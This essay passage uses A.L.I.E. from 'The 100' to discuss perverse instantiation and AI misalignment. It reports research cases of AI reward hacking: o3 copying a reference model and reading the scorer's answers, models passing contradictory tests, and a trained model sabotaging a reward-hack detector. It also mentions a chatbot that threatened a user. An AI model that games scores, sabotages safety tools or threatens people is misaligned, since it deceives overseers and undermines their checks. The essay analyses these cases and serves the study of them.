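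A.L.I.E. warns that the reactors will make 96 per cent of the Earth's surface uninhabitable in six months (BuddyTV reports 97). She is right about the danger, and rescuing people from a real catastrophe doesn't sound perverse. Mark Oshiro, reviewing the finale in *Mark Watches ‘The 100’*, believes her warning but thinks she was wrong to assume that the ends justified the means.

That seems right, and A.L.I.E. had also known about the reactors for four months without telling anyone who might have found another solution. She was wrong that the City was the only way to save humanity, since some people survive the second disaster in a bunker and others in space, though the All The Tropes page on *The 100* records that people in the bunker resorted to cannibalism and made refusing to take part punishable by death. The reactors also don't excuse the war, which A.L.I.E. started 97 years earlier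 and which left almost nobody to look after them.

The Fandomentals' reviewer calls the whole reactor plot a badly written retcon, meaning a later addition that changes what earlier episodes meant. The plot does blur the example. Before the finale, A.L.I.E. removes pain because that is how she makes life better, but the finale reveals that she is also trying to save people from the reactor meltdowns.

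### Would A.L.I.E. 2.0 have been safe?

Becca's solution was an AI that shares human wants. Bostrom's book discusses a related idea, which Reason summarises: a superintelligence that began as a digital copy of a human brain would presumably keep that person's values and goals, so one should choose the brain wisely.

The design has advantages. Nobody has to define happiness in code, and an AI joined to a human mind could use that mind's unspoken filters against perverse solutions. If a plan horrified the person, the AI would encounter that reaction before acting. This is roughly what Aliman and Kester wanted, though the reaction would be only one person's. An AI that can't exist apart from human consciousness also has an obvious reason not to wipe out humanity.

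An AI can share someone's wants without caring about them. Two people who both want the last ration are rivals. Becca offered her AI to the Ark, where supplies eventually ran short. An AI that felt hunger would have understood the shortage, but it might still have looked after its host first.

Ordinary human wants don't prevent mass killing either. To rescue their people at the end of season 2, Clarke and two friends flood a bunker at Mount Weather with radiation, killing well over 300 people, including many innocent civilians. Clarke later defeats A.L.I.E. with her mind joined to the Flame. TV Fanatic points out that the kill switch looks very much like the lever she pulled at Mount Weather.

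This leaves the question of whose wants count. The Flame has one host at a time, and everyone else has to hope that the host cares about them. The survivors' descendants choose that host by making children with Nightblood fight until only one is alive, which seems a very poor way to follow Bostrom's advice about choosing wisely.

For nearly a century the arrangement works tolerably well. The Flame preserves the memories of earlier Commanders and makes each new one wiser, and nobody uses it to end the world. This is some evidence in favour of the arrangement, but no Commander ever had access to a nuclear arsenal, so the series never tests the second AI with the power that made the first so dangerous.

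In season 6, Sheidheda, a former Commander known as the Dark Commander, survives in the Flame and begins to corrupt its current host, a girl named Madi, and possibly to possess her. All The Tropes argues that the chip isn't to blame for his character, because he was already plainly evil when he was alive. That makes him a stronger counterexample to Becca's design, because the Flame has preserved a tyrant's mind while working as she built it to. The harm doesn't come from misinterpreting his goals or pursuing them in a way he never intended. A bad host can also go on doing harm after death, since his successors carry him with them. Raven saves Madi by removing him from the Flame, but he escapes.

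## How the story has been used and how its lesson has aged

After the first half of the finale aired in May 2016, Tell-Tale TV's reviewer wrote that the title phrase, perverse instantiation, "means doing something good through a perverse means". Her example was A.L.I.E.'s attempt to "save" humanity by uploading everyone's minds. She wondered whether Clarke and her friends would also have to do horrible things, which would give the title a double meaning.

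Perverse instantiation is different from achieving a goal by terrible means, though it's natural to guess that the term means that. When Clarke irradiates Mount Weather to rescue her people, she does terrible harm but gets the result she wanted, and nobody has twisted an instruction. In Bostrom's examples the result itself is wrong, because nobody who asked for smiles wanted paralysed faces. The TV Addict came closer when it told readers that the machine follows the letter of a command and not its spirit.

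The series encourages the mix-up, since A.L.I.E.'s definition and Becca's rebuke in the second half of the finale are both about methods. In a July 2016 review for Mark Watches, Mark Oshiro drew the obvious moral that the second A.L.I.E. was there to give the program a moral context, so that it would work with humanity instead of against it. Someone who thinks the problem is bad methods will want to give the machine rules about methods, but Bostrom would expect it to find a permitted method with an equally bad result.

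Other reviewers didn't see a problem about goals. Den of Geek's review describes a master plan to become an all-powerful AI and calls the storyline "boring and reductive". Pearman (2016), in *The Hive Mind*, pairs A.L.I.E. with Hive, a villain in *Marvel's Agents of S.H.I.E.L.D.* who takes over other people's wills. In the round-table by Pierce and colleagues, Alenka Figa thinks A.L.I.E. is an obvious villain of the top-hat-wearing kind, while Angel Cruz says she never really understood the "no more pain" philosophy. Megan Purdy, who asked the questions, came to like the storyline because A.L.I.E. and Becca, like every other leader on the show, are "doing the right thing" in awful ways. In the MetaFilter thread about the finale, viewers discussed countdowns and Pike's death, and nobody mentioned Bostrom or the risks of real AI.

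### A.L.I.E. in writing about AI

Writers on AI risk have used A.L.I.E. rarely and informally, and no research paper appears to build an argument on her. AISafety.info's introductory article *How do fictional stories illustrate AI misalignment* would be an obvious place for her, but it covers King Midas, golems, HAL, Skynet, *Ex Machina* and a *Mission: Impossible* film instead. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction, and it uses forced smiles to illustrate a badly specified goal. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) uses Bostrom's paperclip robot and then a real case, YouTube's recommendation system, whose goal was to maximise viewing time.

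The neglect is easy to understand. A lecturer can explain the paperclip machine in a sentence, but to explain A.L.I.E. she would need to cover the core command, the diagnosis, the war, the City of Light and the reactors. Someone in the audience is also likely to object that the war isn't a case of perverse instantiation.

*The 100* appears in one research dataset. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used a language model to list 824 works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision, and *The 100* is number 452. For each work, the model recalled the key decisions, wrote a question describing each situation, and supplied what the machine did along with better and worse alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 answers.

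Three people labelled a small part of this set, 264 answers to 51 questions from six works, as desirable or undesirable. *The 100* isn't one of the six, so the published scores don't test anything A.L.I.E. did, but the labelled set includes a similar case by accident. In *The Terminator*, Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat to itself. The model got this wrong and wrote a Skynet that plans a nuclear strike out of an "imperative to preserve life on this planet", which is closer to A.L.I.E. All three labellers rejected the strike, as did Gemini, the Google model under test, when it had a set of rules to apply.

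Sermanet and colleagues also used a model to tag the reasons for bad decisions in 783 of the works. The most common was misinterpretation of directives, at 14.8 per cent, just ahead of utilitarian calculation, at 14.6 per cent. A.L.I.E. could fit either category. Literal-minded machines are therefore common in science fiction, but their frequency there isn't evidence of how likely anyone is to build one.

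### Would a dangerous machine be so literal?

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), the cognitive scientist and AI researcher Richard Loosemore criticized the familiar scenario in which a machine told to make people happy straps them down and drugs them. The machine in this scenario understands people well enough to outwit them all, so it knows that they are horrified, that nobody means this by "happiness", and that its programmers may have made a mistake when they wrote its goal. It also knows that its own reasoning is fallible, yet it acts as though its conclusion couldn't be wrong. Loosemore called the assumption that a machine would behave this way the doctrine of logical infallibility. He argued that a machine that ignored such glaring signs of error here would presumably ignore them everywhere, and so would never become competent enough to threaten anyone.

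Rob Bensinger had already answered an earlier version of this objection in *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013), an essay on the forum LessWrong. Like Bostrom, he held that a superintelligence could understand its makers' intentions without having any motive to fulfil them. Giving the machine the goal of doing what we mean would solve the problem, but somebody would have to write that goal in code. Bensinger added that the programmers have to get the goal right while the machine is still too simple to understand it, because once it is clever enough to explain their mistake, it may no longer let them correct it.

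A.L.I.E. illustrates the disagreement. Becca recoils when A.L.I.E. answers "Too many people", and Loosemore would expect a competent machine to treat that reaction as evidence that it had misunderstood "better". That follows if A.L.I.E.'s goal is defined by what Becca had in mind. But if her goal is in effect to reduce a running total of pain, Becca's horror isn't evidence of an error by that standard, and only helps A.L.I.E. predict that Becca will try to switch her off.

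I think most readers would agree that Bensinger wins the argument on logic, but logic doesn't settle Loosemore's second point. Loosemore doubted that anyone could build a general intelligence around one isolated goal statement. He expected a working mind to balance a huge number of weak constraints at once, with its idea of happiness tied to everything else it knew. Modern language models look more like this than like Bostrom's machine. They also reverse the order of events in Bensinger's argument, because a model learns what people mean by "happy" from an enormous amount of text before its developers train it to behave in any particular way.

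Sermanet and colleagues agree with Loosemore, though they don't use his terms. They propose a "Paperclip Paradox", in which an AI that makes trivial mistakes about its directives may be powerful in some narrow field but is unlikely to be broadly powerful. Their evidence is how well Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human labels. People approved of the choices made by the machines in the original stories only 21.2 per cent of the time. The table gives the model's agreement on the 189 answers on which the labellers were unanimous, first with an ordinary prompt and then with an adversarial one that told it to reverse its understanding of good and bad.

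| Rules in the prompt | Ordinary prompt | Adversarial prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| "Do what is best for humanity" | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Three Laws, amended once by the model | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| 128 rules from science fiction, amended ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

The first row isn't strictly comparable with the rest because the model had no rules to apply. It had to classify each answer by whether it was desirable, which is a vaguer test than whether it breaks a rule.

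The command in the second row, "Do what is best for humanity", is nearly the same as A.L.I.E.'s core command. It is as vague as "make life better", yet the model did about as well with it as with most of the longer lists, because it interpreted the command as a sensible person would. This counts against the simplest moral people draw from A.L.I.E., that vague wishes are deadly and a careful programmer would have written a longer one.

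The right-hand column is evidence against the paradox, however. Random guessing would score about 51 per cent. To score 23.3, the model has to recognise which answers people want and then mark them the wrong way round, so it kept its common sense and used it for the opposite purpose, as Bensinger said could happen. The test also measures only judgement, because the model classified answers that somebody else might carry out. Bostrom grants from the start that his machine understands human intentions, so it would do well on the test too, and showing that a model has this understanding cannot refute his argument.

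### What trained systems do with a score

A better test is to give a system a task whose score doesn't fully capture its purpose, and see what the system does. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported several such cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model without changing the program's behaviour. It sometimes skipped the training and copied an existing reference model to where the finished one should go. In another task, which rewarded fast code, o3 searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer that program had already computed, and returned it.

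METR counted reward hacking in 39 of o3's 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks, or about 30 per cent, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set of software tasks. The most likely explanation is that the model could see exactly how the research tasks were scored. METR also asked o3 ten times whether its cheating was consistent with what the user intended, and it answered no each time.

That is hard to reconcile with Loosemore's view, because the model could do difficult research engineering and recognize what people wanted from it, and it still cheated. But the behavior also falls short of what Bostrom described, since nothing suggests that o3 had high scores as a general goal and was waiting for a chance to pursue them. It cheated in some tasks and worked honestly in most, which looks more like a habit picked up in training than a plan.

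*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures the same tendency more cleanly. It takes existing programming problems and alters the tests so that they contradict the written instructions. A program that follows the instructions can't pass, so every pass is a cheat. On one version built from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time. Firmly telling models to stop and report a faulty test reduced cheating a great deal on short problems, and less on large ones. Wording does matter, then, but the useful instruction here was about what to do when the score and the purpose conflict, and Becca never gave A.L.I.E. one like it.

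The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says early evidence suggests that more capable systems are more likely to exploit feedback processes. If that trend holds, it goes against the hope that better understanding alone will remove the problem. The report also says it is unclear whether current research on misalignment will be enough as capabilities grow.

The most surprising result comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues. The researchers further trained a pretrained model on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit early with a success code so that the tests appear to pass. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for passing tests on real training tasks that they knew were vulnerable to these tricks. The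 model learned to cheat, as they expected, but at about the same point it also began misbehaving in other ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of runs.

Perverse instantiation doesn't predict this. Sabotaging a safety tool earned the model no points, so it wasn't satisfying any criterion in an unintended way. The researchers think the model associates cheating with being a bad actor generally, so rewarding cheating also strengthens other bad behaviour. Their remedy supports this explanation. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated at least as much, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The setup was artificial, since the researchers chose tasks that were vulnerable to cheating and taught the model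 the tricks in advance.

A.L.I.E. differs from these systems in where her goal comes from. Becca gives her one command in words, which A.L.I.E. can recite accurately, and everything she does follows from it. A language model has no single command like this. Its developers adjust it using a very large number of scored examples, a company and a user then each add instructions, and the goals it ends up with can differ from all of these. If a developer asks the model for its core command, the answer will be plausible but may not describe what the model will do when a test is easy to fool. Anthropic's researchers saw a version of this when ordinary safety training made their model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved while working on tasks.

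AI systems can also misbehave without pursuing a goal too literally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack, expose and ruin them, though nobody had asked it for anything that threats would satisfy.

### Should anyone teach with such stories?

The case for using A.L.I.E. as an example is that she is memorable and her command sounds kind. People can dismiss the paperclip example by saying that nobody would be foolish enough to give a superintelligence that goal, but plenty of people would happily tell one to make life better. A.L.I.E. also knows what Becca thinks of her plan, which makes her a better introduction to Bensinger's argument than Midas, whose gift has no mind and so couldn't know anything. The show also let television viewers who were unlikely to read *Superintelligence* hear a character say "perverse instantiation."

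Bostrom himself supplied the main argument against using stories like this one to judge real risks. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, he described a "good-story bias". People get their sense of which futures are realistic partly from films and novels, so they probably overestimate the likelihood of futures that make good stories. He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without another civilisation replacing it. Such a film would have no plot, but that doesn't make the event less likely.

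Season 3 fits this bias. A.L.I.E. has a face and takes a throne. She explains her reasons to the heroine, who has a lever within reach and time to argue. In the failures that worry Bostrom most, the machine reveals nothing until it is too late to stop it. The reward hacking that researchers find would be even harder to dramatize, since it mostly consists of a program appearing to pass its tests. AISafety.info similarly complains that some dangerous scenarios get little coverage because they wouldn't make interesting media, and it advises readers to treat stories as illustrations, not arguments.

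That advice is easy to forget, as a master's thesis from Harvard Extension School shows. In *Exploring Posthuman Conundrums and Policy Recommendations for Fostering Peaceful Co-Existence*, Anderson Ravindran (2018) studied how people treat conscious machines in the television series *Westworld* and *Humans*. He found a strong correlation between efforts to control the machines and ill treatment of them, and recommended policies. The worry may be a good one, and A.L.I.E.'s secrecy about the reactors fits it. But a correlation in two dramas reflects what their writers found dramatic, and they could have reversed it with a different script without changing anything about real machines.

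A newer objection, which was not a concern in 2016, is that language models may infer from such stories how an AI is supposed to behave. They learn from text that includes plot summaries, reviews and fan arguments about murderous computers, and developers then tell them that they are AIs. The Anthropic experiment gives this idea some support, since it shows that a model's behaviour can depend on what sort of character an action seems to imply. It's still difficult to tell how much fiction contributes. Stories about machines resisting shutdown came long before any machine did so, but Turner's proof gives a reason to expect machines with many different goals to resist, even if they were never trained on fiction.
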